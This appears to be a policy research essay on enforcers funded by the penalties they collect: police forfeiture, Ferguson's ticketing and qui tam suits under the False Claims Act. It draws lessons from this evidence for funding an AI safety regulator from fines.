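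*Does Forfeiture Work*, a study by the Institute for Justice, which litigates against forfeiture, describes how Detroit police took two cars from Stephanie Wilson, a nursing student, within months of each other. They found no drugs either time and never charged her. Getting the second car back would have cost her $1,800 plus towing and storage, though she had bought it for little more than half that. Over two years, law enforcement in the surrounding county seized more than 2,600 vehicles from owners like Wilson and raised $1.2 million. That is less than $500 per vehicle, so hiring a lawyer makes no sense for most owners.

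For most of American history, the government used civil forfeiture mainly against pirate ships and cargoes with unpaid tariffs. Congress extended it to the drug trade in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1984 law let federal agencies keep the proceeds and share them with local police. Many states copied the idea. Today 44 states and the federal government give law enforcement some of the proceeds, often all of them. Lawmakers intended this to shift enforcement toward drug cases, but what was sacrificed for that shift remains an open question.

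States differ in how much of the proceeds from seized property police may keep. In Maine, the proceeds go to the state's general fund, while in most states police can keep everything. Simply comparing these states would be misleading, because the states that let police keep property also differ in other ways. For example, in Makowsky and colleagues' data, counties in those states have larger Black and Hispanic populations.

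### Arrests for drugs, drunk driving and prostitution

Makowsky and colleagues avoided this problem by studying what happened when local governments ran short of money. They used records of 31 million arrests by 4,874 police departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012. In 31 of the states, police could keep at least half of what they seized, and in the other five they could not. A deficit can change policing in any state, for example by forcing a town to cut its police force, but it gives police a reason to look for property to seize only where they can keep it. The researchers therefore tested whether deficits affected arrests differently in the two groups of states.

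They expected the biggest difference in offenses that nobody reports. Burglary victims call the police, so the public can judge the department by its *clearance rate*, the share of reported crimes for which police identify or charge a suspect. Drug users don't report themselves, so the number of drug arrests depends on how hard police look. Drug cases also tend to involve cash that police can seize, while assault cases usually involve nothing they can take.

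Their estimates imply roughly the following percentage changes in arrests when a county's combined local deficit rises by ten percentage points as a share of spending.

| Arrests | States where police can't keep property | States where police can | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Drugs, Black | −12% | 0% | Yes |
| Drugs, Hispanic | −8% | +1% | Yes |
| Drugs, white | −1% | 0% | No |
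| Drunk driving, Black | −15% | 0% | Yes |
| Drunk driving, Hispanic | −13% | 0% | Yes |
| Drunk driving, white | −7% | −1% | No |
| Prostitution, Black | −11% | −1% | Yes |
| Prostitution, Hispanic | −11% | −1% | Yes |
| Prostitution, white | −11% | 0% | Yes |

Judging by the percentages, police who couldn't keep seized property made fewer of these arrests as money got tight, while police who could keep it carried on as before. Makowsky and colleagues describe this slightly differently, as arrests rising with deficits where police can keep property. Keeping the proceeds seems to have protected profitable policing from budget cuts. Seizures of cash and cars followed a similar pattern.

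The study found no detectable difference in total drug arrests across all races between the two groups of states, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. The study is therefore better evidence that letting police keep the proceeds changes whom they arrest, and for what, than that it increases enforcement overall.

The results also rest heavily on five states, which supply only about a tenth of the observations. Makowsky and colleagues calculated their margins of error as though each county were a separate test, but every county in a state has the same retention rule, so the findings probably look more certain than they are. Police in strict states can sometimes hand a case to the federal government and receive a share of the proceeds under federal rules. This would make the two groups of states look more alike, so the study may understate the effect of letting police keep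 the money.

The racial gap may have causes other than prejudice, though Makowsky and colleagues don't rule prejudice out. They cite research showing that Black dealers more often sold crack in open-air markets, where an officer could see the sale, while white dealers more often sold powder cocaine in private to friends and associates. Arrests on the street take less work. Police who raided student housing near a university might also hear from angry officials and parents. The evidence is consistent with police turning to people who were easy to catch and poorly placed to fight back, but it doesn't show any preference for large cases.

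### When the county takes the money back

When the law lets police keep what they seize, the government that funds them can cut their budget in return, so they don't necessarily end up richer. *Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) found that American counties did this. The study combined county budgets with federal records of seizures in the 1990s, and with state records collected for the study from Arizona, California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania.

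For each dollar that police seized through the federal program, counties cut police funding the next year by an estimated $1.55 in the national sample and $1.31 in the five states. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out a cut of exactly one dollar. Most of the money seems to have gone to courts and jails. Counties with larger deficits took back more, and in hard times they put more into public welfare. When police seized property under state law, the cuts were smaller, around 25 to 40 cents per dollar, and Baicker and Jacobson found them statistically indistinguishable from zero.

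Baicker and Jacobson used mayoral elections to test whether police were seizing more because they expected budget cuts, rather than seizures leading to the cuts. Big cities tend to spend more on police in election years for reasons unrelated to crime. An extra dollar of police funding reduced seizures by only about six cents, far too little to explain the pattern.

Police responded to how much money they kept after county budget cuts. Baicker and Jacobson found that in states where counties cut police budgets heavily in response to seizures, a more generous state law made almost no difference to drug arrests. In states where counties cut less, a law that let police keep ten percentage points more of the proceeds was associated with about 17 more drug arrests per 100,000 residents, against an average of 446. State sharing rules didn't change during the period, however, so this result depends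 on comparing states that may differ in other ways.

Where police actually kept more of the money, a smaller share of their drug arrests were also for selling and a larger share for possession. Baicker and Jacobson connect this to an account of New York City police in the 1980s, whose superiors told them to set up roadblocks on the southbound lanes of Interstate 95, where they could find buyers carrying cash, rather than the northbound lanes, where they would have found sellers carrying drugs. This is similar to Landes and Posner's worry that an enforcer might wait for a crime to become more profitable, since the police chose to stop people when there was money to seize rather than when there were drugs.

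If an AI regulator kept the fines it collected, the effect would depend on how the legislature adjusted its grant. If the legislature cut the grant by whatever the regulator actually collected, an extra $1 million fine would add nothing to its budget, so the regulator would have no financial incentive to impose it. If the legislature instead forecast $20 million in fines and cut the grant by that amount in advance, the regulator would keep every dollar above the forecast and would have to lay people off if it fell short. The incentive is much stronger in the second case, even though the regulator's expected budget is the same.

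### Traffic tickets and the Ferguson report

Fines from traffic tickets usually go to the city's general fund rather than to the police. Ticketing still responds to the city's finances, which suggests that the department's own budget isn't the only thing that matters. Mughan and Singla (2023), in *Police issue more traffic tickets when cities need revenue*, found that police write more tickets when their city is short of money, but only if the city government keeps the revenue. Judges in those cities also tended to suspend licenses more quickly. An earlier study by Thomas Garrett and Gary Wagner found that tickets in North Carolina's counties increased after bad fiscal years between 1990 and 2003.

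A police chief who wants to keep the job has a political reason to care about the city's revenue, because a mayor or city manager appoints the chief and helps set the department's budget. The U.S. Department of Justice documented this in its 2015 report on Ferguson, Missouri, written after a police officer there shot and killed Michael Brown. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2018) reproduces some of the messages that investigators found. In March 2010, the city's finance director warned the police chief that it would be hard to raise collections the next year "unless ticket writing ramps up significantly", and mentioned a large shortfall in sales tax. The city manager replied "Awesome! Thanks!" when the chief reported in January 2013 that the municipal court had taken in more than $2 million in a calendar year for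 the first time.

Officers of every rank told Justice Department investigators that their superiors stressed revenue heavily. Some of the charges were for very minor conduct. Between 2011 and 2013, Black residents received 95% of the charges for "Manner of Walking in Roadway" and 94% of those for failure to comply. The department concluded that different rates of lawbreaking could not explain the burden on Black residents. Unpaid fines created more work because they led to further fines and arrest warrants.

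Ferguson is a case about fines, since Missouri state law didn't let police keep forfeited property. It shows that paying fines into a general fund doesn't remove the incentive to enforce for revenue if whoever controls the fund also controls the enforcer and knows how much each kind of case brings in. The incentive would be weaker with a national treasury, because an AI regulator's fines would be tiny beside a national budget and a finance minister would have little reason to press for more. It might be stronger in a small state that hosted several large AI developers.

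Tickets written to raise revenue can still make people safer, because speeding is dangerous whatever the officer's motive for stopping it. Graham (2021), in *Essays on Law Enforcement Incentives*, cites work by Makowsky and Stratmann, which found that the extra tickets written by towns short of money reduced traffic accidents. If an AI regulator pursued easy fines for missing safety plans, more companies would probably publish their plans on time, which would also have some value.

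### Unsolved crimes

None of this yet shows that writing more tickets displaces other police work. A town could write more tickets and solve just as many murders, especially if the revenue paid for detectives.

Goldstein and colleagues matched the finances of 5,935 municipalities in 2007 and 2012 with federal data on how many reported crimes their police cleared. On average, fines, fees and forfeitures made up about 2% of the revenue a city raised itself, or roughly $10 per resident. In about 6% of cities, they made up more than 10%.

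They first compared cities within the same county, adjusting for population, crime, police staffing and budgets, income, race and other factors. A city that got one percentage point more of its revenue from fines had a clearance rate for violent crimes that was 0.18 percentage points lower. So a city that got 12% of its revenue from fines would solve about two fewer violent crimes in every hundred than one that got 2%. This result was borderline statistically significant. They found no difference for property crimes.

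The second method produced a far larger effect. Goldstein and colleagues worried that some hidden factor, such as poor relations between police and residents, might cause both heavy fines and unsolved crimes. They therefore used average commuting time as an *instrument*, meaning something that affects how much a city relies on fines but doesn't otherwise affect how many crimes it solves. People with long commutes drive more, which gives police more chances to ticket them. With this method, a one-point rise in the revenue share lowered the clearance rate by 6.1 points for violent crime and 8.4 points for property crime.

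For the average city, a one-point rise means going from 2% of revenue to 3%, a 50% increase in its reliance on fines. Even so, the estimate is hard to believe. If it held across the whole range, the city at 12% would solve 61 fewer violent crimes in every hundred than the city at 2%. The effect is also more than 30 times what the county comparison found. Goldstein and colleagues attribute the gap to the instrument, which measures the effect only in cities that collect more fines because of long commutes. Those cities may well be unusual, but a thirtyfold difference is a lot to explain that way.

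The 6.1-point estimate could be wrong if commuting affects how many crimes are solved in any way other than through fines. In the study's data, doubling the average commute from 15 to 30 minutes raises the share of revenue from fines by only 0.236 percentage points. The estimate implies that the same doubling lowers violent-crime clearance by 1.44 points, since 1.44 divided by 0.236 is 6.1. To raise the revenue share by a full point through commuting alone, the average commute would have to become about 19 times as long. If towns with long commutes solve slightly fewer crimes for some unrelated reason, the method will attribute that difference to fines. Because the method divides by 0.236, the resulting error will be about four times the difference associated with each doubling of the commute.

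The result could have unrelated causes. In a commuter suburb, many residents are away all day and can't witness anything, neighbors may know each other less well, and offenders may come from somewhere else. The county comparison covered only near neighbors, but the commuting analysis covers a whole state, so it compares distant suburbs with farm towns.

Goldstein and colleagues defend using commuting time as an instrument by arguing that it depends mainly on factors cities don't control, such as weather, population growth and roads. They also found no correlation between commuting time and earlier crime or clearance rates, which makes it less likely that crime drove people to live farther from work. But commutes change slowly, so if long commutes lowered clearance rates through fines, they should probably have lowered them a few years earlier too, and those earlier rates would have been correlated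 with commuting time.

The evidence that the effect on violent crime exists only in cities with 28,010 people or fewer is even weaker. The data are consistent with a similar effect in larger cities. In the county comparison, the estimates were nearly the same, at 0.23 points for small cities and 0.20 for large ones. With the commuting instrument, the estimate was higher for large cities, at 7.8 points against 4.8, but it was not statistically significant because there were fewer large cities and commuting predicted their fine revenue poorly. A difference is still plausible, because the small cities averaged 20 full-time officers, who might both write tickets and investigate robberies, while the larger cities averaged 248, many of them in specialized units.

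If heavy fines do leave crimes unsolved, the reason might be that people who have had bad experiences with ticketing stop calling the police or refuse to testify. Detectives would then solve fewer cases even if they worked just as hard. Goldstein and colleagues think the main cause is that police shift effort from solving crimes to collecting fines, but they acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations because they have no data on how officers spend their time.

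### Does the money pay for other police work?

Arrest records don't show police abandoning violent crime. Makowsky and colleagues found no clear change in violent-crime arrests where police could keep property, after accounting for drug arrests and differences between states. Baicker and Jacobson estimated that, in states where counties took back less of the money, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share police could keep was associated with about 14 more arrests per 100,000 residents for a group of serious crimes that includes murder, robbery and burglary. Drug arrests grew faster, so their proportion rose, but since both kinds of arrest increased, police seem to have expanded enforcement rather than shifted it away from serious crime.

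Other studies are less encouraging. Graham compared how much crime-solving and deterrence each county got from its police staff and spending, and found that counties in states with more generous retention rules got less. The Institute for Justice examined Arizona, Hawaii, Iowa, Michigan and Minnesota, and found that departments with more forfeiture money didn't solve more crimes and may have solved fewer violent ones. Drug use didn't fall either. A one-point rise in unemployment was associated with an 11% to 12% increase in forfeiture. The institute's earlier study, *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue*, also linked forfeiture to worsening economic conditions. The institute has an obvious interest in these conclusions, but academic researchers also found that forfeiture rises in hard times.

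Those results are relevant to whether a regulator could use the surplus from easy cases to pay for hard ones. Police could have spent forfeiture money on detectives, but the results suggest that it helped them solve few additional crimes. This may be partly because counties captured so much of the money and partly because the income is unpredictable. Kenneth Burton, the police chief of Columbia, Missouri, called forfeiture money "pennies from heaven" and said that the department tried not to use it for anything it depended on. One officer in the small town of Refugio, Texas, seized $2.8 million in cash during a highway stop in 2002, and the department's forfeitures came to more than three times its annual budget. An agency can buy equipment with a windfall like that, but it can't safely hire an investigator who will expect a salary for twenty years.

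The best evidence in favor of forfeiture comes from the 1984 federal law, which let police in some places keep more of what they seized than their own state had allowed. *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2021) compared those places with others where the law changed little. Where police could keep more, crime fell and drug arrests rose, but road deaths also rose, apparently because police spent less time enforcing traffic laws. This is a fairly direct sign that forfeiture displaced other police work, in this case preventing accidents, where there is no culprit to catch until an accident happens.

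Some defenders of forfeiture accept that the money affects where agencies direct their effort. When Hawaii considered ending the financial incentive in 2019, a prosecutor's office argued for keeping it, warning that agencies would otherwise drop forfeiture cases, "choosing to spend precious human resources on other matters". This implies that the incentive was drawing staff away from those other matters, which a critic would call displacement.

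### Taking the incentive away

If money leads police to pursue certain cases, they should pursue fewer of them when the money is removed. Missouri took a partial step after Ferguson by lowering its cap on the share of revenue that towns could take from traffic fines. The cap had been 30%, according to Reason's *Missouri Law Puts a Cap on Municipal Piracy*. The Missouri Senate's record of *SB 5* shows that the governor signed the bill on July 9, 2015, lowering the cap to 20% across the state and to 12.5% in St. Louis County, where Ferguson is.

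Missouri's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the state could not impose different caps on different counties, as the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Missouri SB 5* explains. In early 2020, the attorney general was still asking for permission to enforce parts of the law that judges had set aside in 2016, according to Tuohey's *Reining in Missouri's Municipalities* (2020). *Dismantling Policing for Profit*, a law review article, concludes that the practice remained a serious problem in the St. Louis area despite the reforms.

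Missouri's experience therefore can't show whether police return to serious crime when fines stop bringing in revenue. *Fines and Fees in Flux* tracks the penalties that defendants in St. Louis received around the time of the reform, but not how officers spent their time. A cap also leaves the incentive in place for towns below it. A town that collects 5% of its revenue from fines and could go to 12% keeps every extra dollar until it reaches the limit.

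New Mexico went further and abolished civil forfeiture in 2015. The most useful test of whether forfeiture had taken police time away from solving crimes would be to compare the change in clearance rates after abolition with the change in neighboring states. Crime rates alone would be less informative because they depend on many things besides how police divide their time.

Enforcers can also get around a reform. Under the federal sharing program, local police can ask a federal agency to "adopt" property they have seized, and then receive up to 80% of the proceeds even if their own state would have given them nothing. Makowsky and colleagues cite research showing that payments from this program increase as state laws become stricter. Critics saw adoption as a way to bypass state law, and the Justice Department at one point stopped adopting local seizures, according to the Congressional Research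 Service's *Asset Forfeiture*. Similarly, if penalties under an AI law went to the state treasury, a state attorney general might instead bring an AI case under a consumer protection law whose penalties went to the office's own fund.

### Rich companies instead of poor drivers

Police and AI regulators differ most in whom they enforce the law against. Drivers fined in Ferguson and people whose cars were seized in Detroit usually could not afford to fight the case, and the amount at stake was usually too small to justify it. The leading AI developers can spend more on one lawsuit than a small regulator spends in a year. They can also lobby the legislature to change the funding rule, which residents of Ferguson could hardly do before the protests.

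Some of these problems are less likely to arise in AI enforcement. Police seeking revenue could bring many cases on weak evidence because hardly anyone contested them, and civil forfeiture law often required owners to prove their innocence. An AI regulator that fined a frontier developer on weak grounds would probably lose. The racial disparities that Makowsky and colleagues found also have no close counterpart among a few large corporations.

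But a regulator facing companies with good lawyers would still prefer easy cases, perhaps even more strongly. Lawyers can add much more work to a case where the facts are open to argument, such as whether a company's testing was adequate, than to one about a missed deadline. A regulator that needed income might therefore pursue violations that are hard to dispute, or small developers who would rather pay than litigate. The police studies make both plausible, but none of them covered an enforcer whose usual targets could outspend it.

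The police studies also can't show whether an AI safety regulator funded by fines would prefer large ones. Ferguson's court could collect more than $2 million a year from minor charges because there were so many people to charge. A regulator overseeing a dozen developers couldn't support itself on small fines unless they accumulated daily, and one large penalty might exceed its whole budget, as the highway seizure did in Refugio. This could push the regulator toward large cases, a pressure police rarely face.

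The difference between crimes that victims report and offenses that police have to look for probably applies to AI safety too. If an AI system causes a visible accident, there will be victims, news coverage and demands for an investigation, whatever the fine is worth. But nobody complains about a gradual decline in testing across the industry, and nobody can calculate a clearance rate for it. The clearance studies looked for neglect in murders, robberies and burglaries, where victims complain and statistics show when a department stops trying. Even there, the more believable comparison showed a small effect. Without complaints or clearance rates, a regulator short of money could cut work on a diffuse risk further before anyone noticed.

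## Court records of qui tam suits under the False Claims Act

Relators under the False Claims Act often sue hospital chains, drug companies and weapons makers. Like large AI developers, and unlike most drivers in Ferguson, these defendants can pay good lawyers for years. The suits are therefore a closer guide than Ferguson to how paid enforcers might treat large AI developers.

The records show that qui tam suits tend strongly to involve losses that can be calculated from bills. They give less support to the idea that relators pursue only large violations, and they contain only weak evidence of displacement.

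### From sealed complaint to payout

Suppose a nurse discovers that a clinic has billed Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, for 1,000 blood tests it never ran, at $200 each. The nurse hires a lawyer and files a complaint in federal court. The court keeps the complaint secret, or *under seal*, and only the government receives a copy. The nurse has to file before anyone else does, because the act bars a second suit based on the same facts. It also restricts suits that repeat what the news or a government report has already disclosed, unless the relator can add knowledge of their own.

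The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate, and judges often allow more. Its lawyers can get documents from the agency that paid the bills and help from the FBI. Afterward, they usually either *intervene*, taking over main responsibility for the case, or decline and leave the relator to pursue it alone. They can also settle with the clinic over the nurse's objections, if a judge finds the terms fair, or ask the judge to dismiss the suit.

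A relator receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government intervenes and 25% to 30% if it declines, according to Engstrom's *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2013). Congress made the second range higher so that relators would continue their suits when officials refused to act for political reasons. If the clinic settled for $400,000, the nurse would receive $60,000 to $100,000 if the government had joined the case and $100,000 to $120,000 if it had declined.

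Settlements of qui tam suits can create a legal form of Becker and Stigler's bribery problem. A relator who gets 30% of a fraud settlement but 100% of a settlement for wrongful dismissal has a reason to let the defendant label most of the money as compensation for the dismissal. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question let the Justice Department veto such a deal. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, requires the department to show good cause for its objection if it earlier declined to take over the case.

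### Counting the loss

A defendant who loses at trial pays three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. When Engstrom wrote, the penalty was between $5,500 and $11,000. The clinic's false bills cost Medicare $200,000, so it would owe at least $6.1 million ($600,000 in damages and at least $5.5 million in penalties), which gives it a good reason to settle.

Most of the loss can be calculated from the billing records. Each bill lists the service the clinic claims to have provided, the date, the patient and the price, so the loss is the sum of the prices on the false bills. The nurse's lawyer still has to prove that the clinic knew the bills were false, which can be hard when the dispute is about medical judgment. Relators and the government pursue some of those harder cases anyway, evidently because a large, countable loss can make up for the difficulty of proof.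 The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* lists medically unnecessary care among the three major areas of health care enforcement that year.

The penalty for each claim also makes it profitable to pursue small losses that happen many times. The clinic took only $200 at a time from a program that a whole country pays for, so the harm was spread out, but each false bill had a date, an amount and a known culprit. The harm from a gradual decline in AI safety testing is also spread out, but the decline has no equivalent of a false bill.

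### Where the money comes from

The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* cover October 1986 to September 2025. Settlements and judgments totaled $85.7 billion, of which $61 billion (71%) came from qui tam suits. Relators received almost $10 billion. They filed 31 suits in fiscal 1987 and 1,297 in fiscal 2025, the most in any year.

The money comes mostly from health care, as the totals for the whole period show.

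| Agency that lost money | Qui tam suits | Share of suits | Recovered in qui tam suits | Share of recoveries | Recovered per suit filed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Health and Human Services | 10,487 | 57% | $46.7 billion | 77% | $4.5 million |
| Defense | 1,883 | 10% | $4.8 billion | 8% | $2.6 million |
| All others | 5,883 | 32% | $9.4 billion | 15% | $1.6 million |

Defense suits have recovered only about a tenth as much as health care suits, though the military also spends enormous sums. Losses may be easier to calculate for a false medical bill than for a defect in a custom-built submarine. Health care may also have more fraud, or more employees who see it. Some of Engstrom's sources attributed the gap to Defense Department officials, who they said resist these suits because many of them expect to work in the industry later. The totals are consistent with all of these explanations.

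Over the whole period, 87% of qui tam money came from suits that the government had joined or otherwise pursued. But in the five fiscal years to 2025, about a third came from suits that the government declined and relators pursued alone. A single $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, accounts for much of that, and without it the share would be about a quarter. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* points out that Janssen has appealed and the government has not yet collected anything.

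This also makes the 2025 payments to relators look small. They were $330 million, or 6% of the year's qui tam recoveries, but the Justice Department bases relators' shares on the money it has collected. In the years up to 2024, relators received about 17% of the money from cases the government pursued and 24% from those it declined.

### Which suits the government joins

Engstrom obtained a list of more than 4,000 unsealed suits filed between 1986 and 2011, matched it with court dockets, and read the files of 460 suits from a random sample. About 3,000 more suits were still under seal, many because the government was still investigating them. The government probably joined a smaller share of all suits than of the unsealed ones.

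The Justice Department joined about a quarter of these qui tam suits. Around 90% of the suits it joined recovered money, and around 90% of those it declined recovered nothing. Defense lawyers conclude that declined suits are worthless. Relators' lawyers reply that suits succeed because the government joins them, since it can get evidence more easily and can threaten to ban a company from federal contracts. Engstrom found that the department has a substantial ability to pick out strong cases, and found little sign of party politics in its choices. But its decisions also depended on how busy its lawyers were and who the defendant was, so a declined suit is not necessarily weak.

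Engstrom's earlier study, *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, found that experienced qui tam lawyers got substantially better results than newcomers, contrary to critics' worry about law firms that file weak cases in bulk. This may be partly because well-known lawyers can choose the best cases. The government was also much more likely to join suits brought by experienced lawyers. Engstrom considers this potentially perverse, because an understaffed Justice Department would do more good by leaving capable lawyers to work alone and helping struggling ones.

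The Justice Department hardly ever used its power to end a suit. It ended none of the 460 suits, and a search of all the dockets found only 30 that it had ended, nearly all because of a procedural bar or classified information. One official told Congress that the department did not routinely use resources to determine whether a suit was frivolous. In practice, the department has used screening to decide which relators to help, and has left the courts to deal with bad cases.

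Recoveries jump in the quarter that ends on September 30, the last day of the government's financial year. The department announces its annual total soon afterwards, and Engstrom takes the jump as a strong sign that its lawyers hurry to finish settlements in time. But recovery amounts are about as high in the following quarter, which is harder to explain that way. If Engstrom is right, Lemos and Minzner's point about salaried agencies applies here, since these lawyers care about the total though they keep none of it.

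Government lawyers might favor large cases, or they might favor small, easy ones if they want to win often. David Kwok, whose work Engstrom discusses, looked for a separate cluster of small recoveries, which would suggest that the government was helping with minor cases, and found none. But relators may not file small cases unless they expect the government to join, so the cases that would form such a cluster may not exist.

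### Searching public data for fraud

Relators no longer need to work for the company they sue. *Data miners* search public records for signs of fraud, and the Justice Department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) attributes more than 1,300 qui tam suits since fiscal 2024 to them, which is more than 45% of the total.

Many qui tam suits concern the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small employers during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government published data about the borrowers, and Foley & Lardner's *AI Data Mining and PPP False Claims Act Cases* (2026) describes how relators' lawyers use AI tools to search it. Most first loans were limited to companies with no more than 500 employees, and a typical target is a company that qualified only by leaving its affiliates' employees out of its headcount. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Sniffs Out Covid Loan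 Fraud as DOJ Sleuth Suing From Afar* reports that one lawyer in Provo, Utah, has filed 31 of these suits, and that a single loan fraud is often far too small to justify a full federal investigation.

Pandemic-relief suits are the best evidence that payment by results does not always favor large violations. They have produced about 840 settlements and judgments worth just over $850 million, or roughly $1 million each. Health care suits have averaged $4.5 million per suit filed, including those that failed. When software makes violations easy to find, a relator can make money from small ones because the lower penalties take less work to pursue.

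The suits cluster where the government has published data. Between fiscal 2019 and 2025, new health care suits went from 451 to 458 and defense suits stayed at 41, while all other suits rose from 149 to 798. The growth did not replace health care enforcement, but nearly all of it involved frauds that leave evidence in public files. An AI law that required companies to publish safety plans would create similar evidence of missing or incomplete plans, but not of tests that a company quietly stopped running.

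Data miners also seem to bring weaker cases than the government does. More than three-quarters of the pandemic-relief settlements and judgments came from cases the Justice Department started itself, and the department infers that relators' suits succeed less often. But its lawyers can see loan records that the public can't, and many of the relators' suits are too recent to have ended. According to Dorsey's *DOJ Launches FOCUS Initiative*, the department wants to discourage data miners from filing suits so weak that a judge would dismiss them at the outset.

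It is unclear how much of the surge is due to AI. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) quotes lawyers who see a new influx of AI-assisted complaints, but the official figures don't separate these from suits that rely on ordinary data analysis. Since April 30, 2026, the department has invited data miners to explain their methods to its fraud lawyers, and it promises to give priority to those who check their findings carefully and understand the rules of the program in question.

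The Justice Department needs a way to set priorities because its lawyers have to look at every complaint. A data miner who can produce a hundred complaints in a week leaves the government most of the work of checking them. An AI safety regulator that had to review every private suit would have the same problem, and its technical staff would be harder to replace than fraud lawyers.

### Has any of this displaced other work?

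A nurse who sues a clinic would probably not have investigated defense contractors otherwise. Qui tam suits can therefore hardly displace other enforcement work by relators, though they could displace work by the Justice Department.

The department's figures show its own defense fraud work shrinking as relators' health care suits increased, as it would have if those suits were taking up its lawyers' time. In fiscal 1987, the department took on 340 fraud matters that had not come from relators, 236 of them about defense. By 2002, the total had fallen to 61 and the defense matters to 16, while relators' health care suits had risen from 3 to 194. But the Cold War also ended during those years and military spending fell, which could explain some of the decline. Relators also filed more defense suits in the 1990s and may have reached some of the same frauds first.

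Relators' suits doubled between 2019 and 2025, and the Justice Department's other matters rose from 150 to 401. There is therefore no sign that the increase in relators' suits has reduced the number of cases the government starts.

### Savings in Medicare

Recoveries measure only what fraudsters pay back. The suits may save much more by leading other clinics to stop committing fraud. Jetson Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (2023) follows Medicare spending on several kinds of care that large whistleblower suits had targeted. It uses spending on other kinds of care to estimate what Medicare would have spent without the suits. The suits produced settlements of about $1.9 billion, and the estimated fall in spending was roughly $19 billion, ten times as much.

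The tenfold figure isn't representative of all suits, because Leder-Luis chose successful cases about large, expensive frauds, and most suits recover nothing. Some of the drop in spending may also come from frightened doctors no longer giving treatments that patients needed. Even so, half the estimated savings would still be several times larger than the settlements.

This is good evidence that paying relators produces more enforcement and that the enforcement works, but not that relators pursue the right frauds. Leder-Luis could measure the savings because Medicare records every bill, and the same records make damages easy to count. The evidence of deterrence therefore comes from the part of the law where private enforcement should work best. If a hospital left its wards dangerously short of nurses but billed accurately, its patients might suffer more than Medicare loses from the clinic's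 fake blood tests, yet there might be no false bill to sue over and no savings to measure.

Court records can't show how many such cases there are, because a record exists only once someone files a suit. To find out whether relators neglect some frauds, a researcher would need a separate measure of fraud, such as audits of a random sample of payments in every federal program. If health care had 77% of the fraud by value, its 77% share of qui tam recoveries would not indicate any skew. Even that comparison would leave out harms that cost the government nothing, which include most of the dangers people worry about from advanced AI.

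### The challenge in *Zafirov*

The qui tam provisions may not survive in their present form. In 2024, Judge Kathryn Mizelle, in Florida, became the first judge to strike them down, in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. Mizelle reasoned that a relator exercises so much government power that the Constitution requires an official appointment. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court unanimously reversed that conclusion on September 1, 2026, holding that relators are not government officers. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) says the court ruled this way because relators never hold anything like a continuing position.

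The appeals court did not rule on the defendants' broader argument and sent it back to the Florida judge. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed, and the defendants argue that Congress can't hand part of that job to private people. They had until October 16 to ask the appeals court to reconsider and until November 30 to petition the Supreme Court, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Qui tam suits continue in the meantime.

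The Supreme Court may yet decide whether the qui tam provisions are constitutional. In 2023, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that they inhabit "something of a constitutional twilight zone", and two other justices agreed that the Court should consider the issue in a suitable case, according to the law firm Seyfarth. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co* records that on May 18, 2026, the Court declined to hear a constitutional challenge from the drug company Eli Lilly. Janssen has raised the same argument in its appeal, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, so the $1.6 billion judgment depends partly on how the courts resolve it.

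Defenders of the law rely on history, and *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II* describes a 1791 case that *Zafirov*'s critics can cite. A private informer sued a customs officer, Samuel Dodge, for letting a ship unload molasses in the dark. The $400 penalty was to be split equally between the informer and the government. Dodge asked President Washington for a pardon. Washington consulted Alexander Hamilton, and they concluded that the president could cancel the government's half of the fine but not the informer's. The article argues that private enforcement conflicts with the president's powers only in a few narrow situations, and then only if the government lacks enough control over the suit.

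An AI version could be more exposed to this challenge than the False Claims Act, because a relator under the existing law sues over money the government has lost, while someone who sued a developer for skipping a safety test would be suing over a danger to the public. One appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, has argued that Congress can't let private plaintiffs sue "for wrongs done to society in general", which describes such a suit quite well. Congress could reduce the risk by letting the government take over or dismiss any case.

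### What could replace the false invoice

The False Claims Act already covers some safety failures by companies that sell to the government. The Justice Department has pursued contractors that knowingly broke the cybersecurity rules in their contracts. If a contract required an AI developer to run certain tests, and the developer skipped them and billed the government anyway, a relator could probably sue on similar grounds.

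A recent case about vaccine trials shows how easily such a suit can fail. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, Judge Don Willett (2026) recounts that Brook Jackson spent about two weeks in 2020 overseeing trial sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. Jackson reported concerns about the trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and lost the job the same day. Jackson's suit alleged that Pfizer had given the FDA manipulated data, leading the government to approve and buy a vaccine it would otherwise have refused. The alleged fraud concerned the tests rather than the billing. Pfizer had agreed to supply 100 million doses, and no one claimed it had charged for doses it didn't deliver.

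The government declined to take over Jackson's case and later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden the FDA with demands for documents. The appeals court agreed to the dismissal on November 13, 2026. Whether or not Jackson's claims had merit, a relator who questioned the testing of an AI system that the government wanted to use could meet the same objections. The government's power to dismiss helps protect qui tam suits from constitutional challenge, but it also lets officials stop a suit that embarrasses them.

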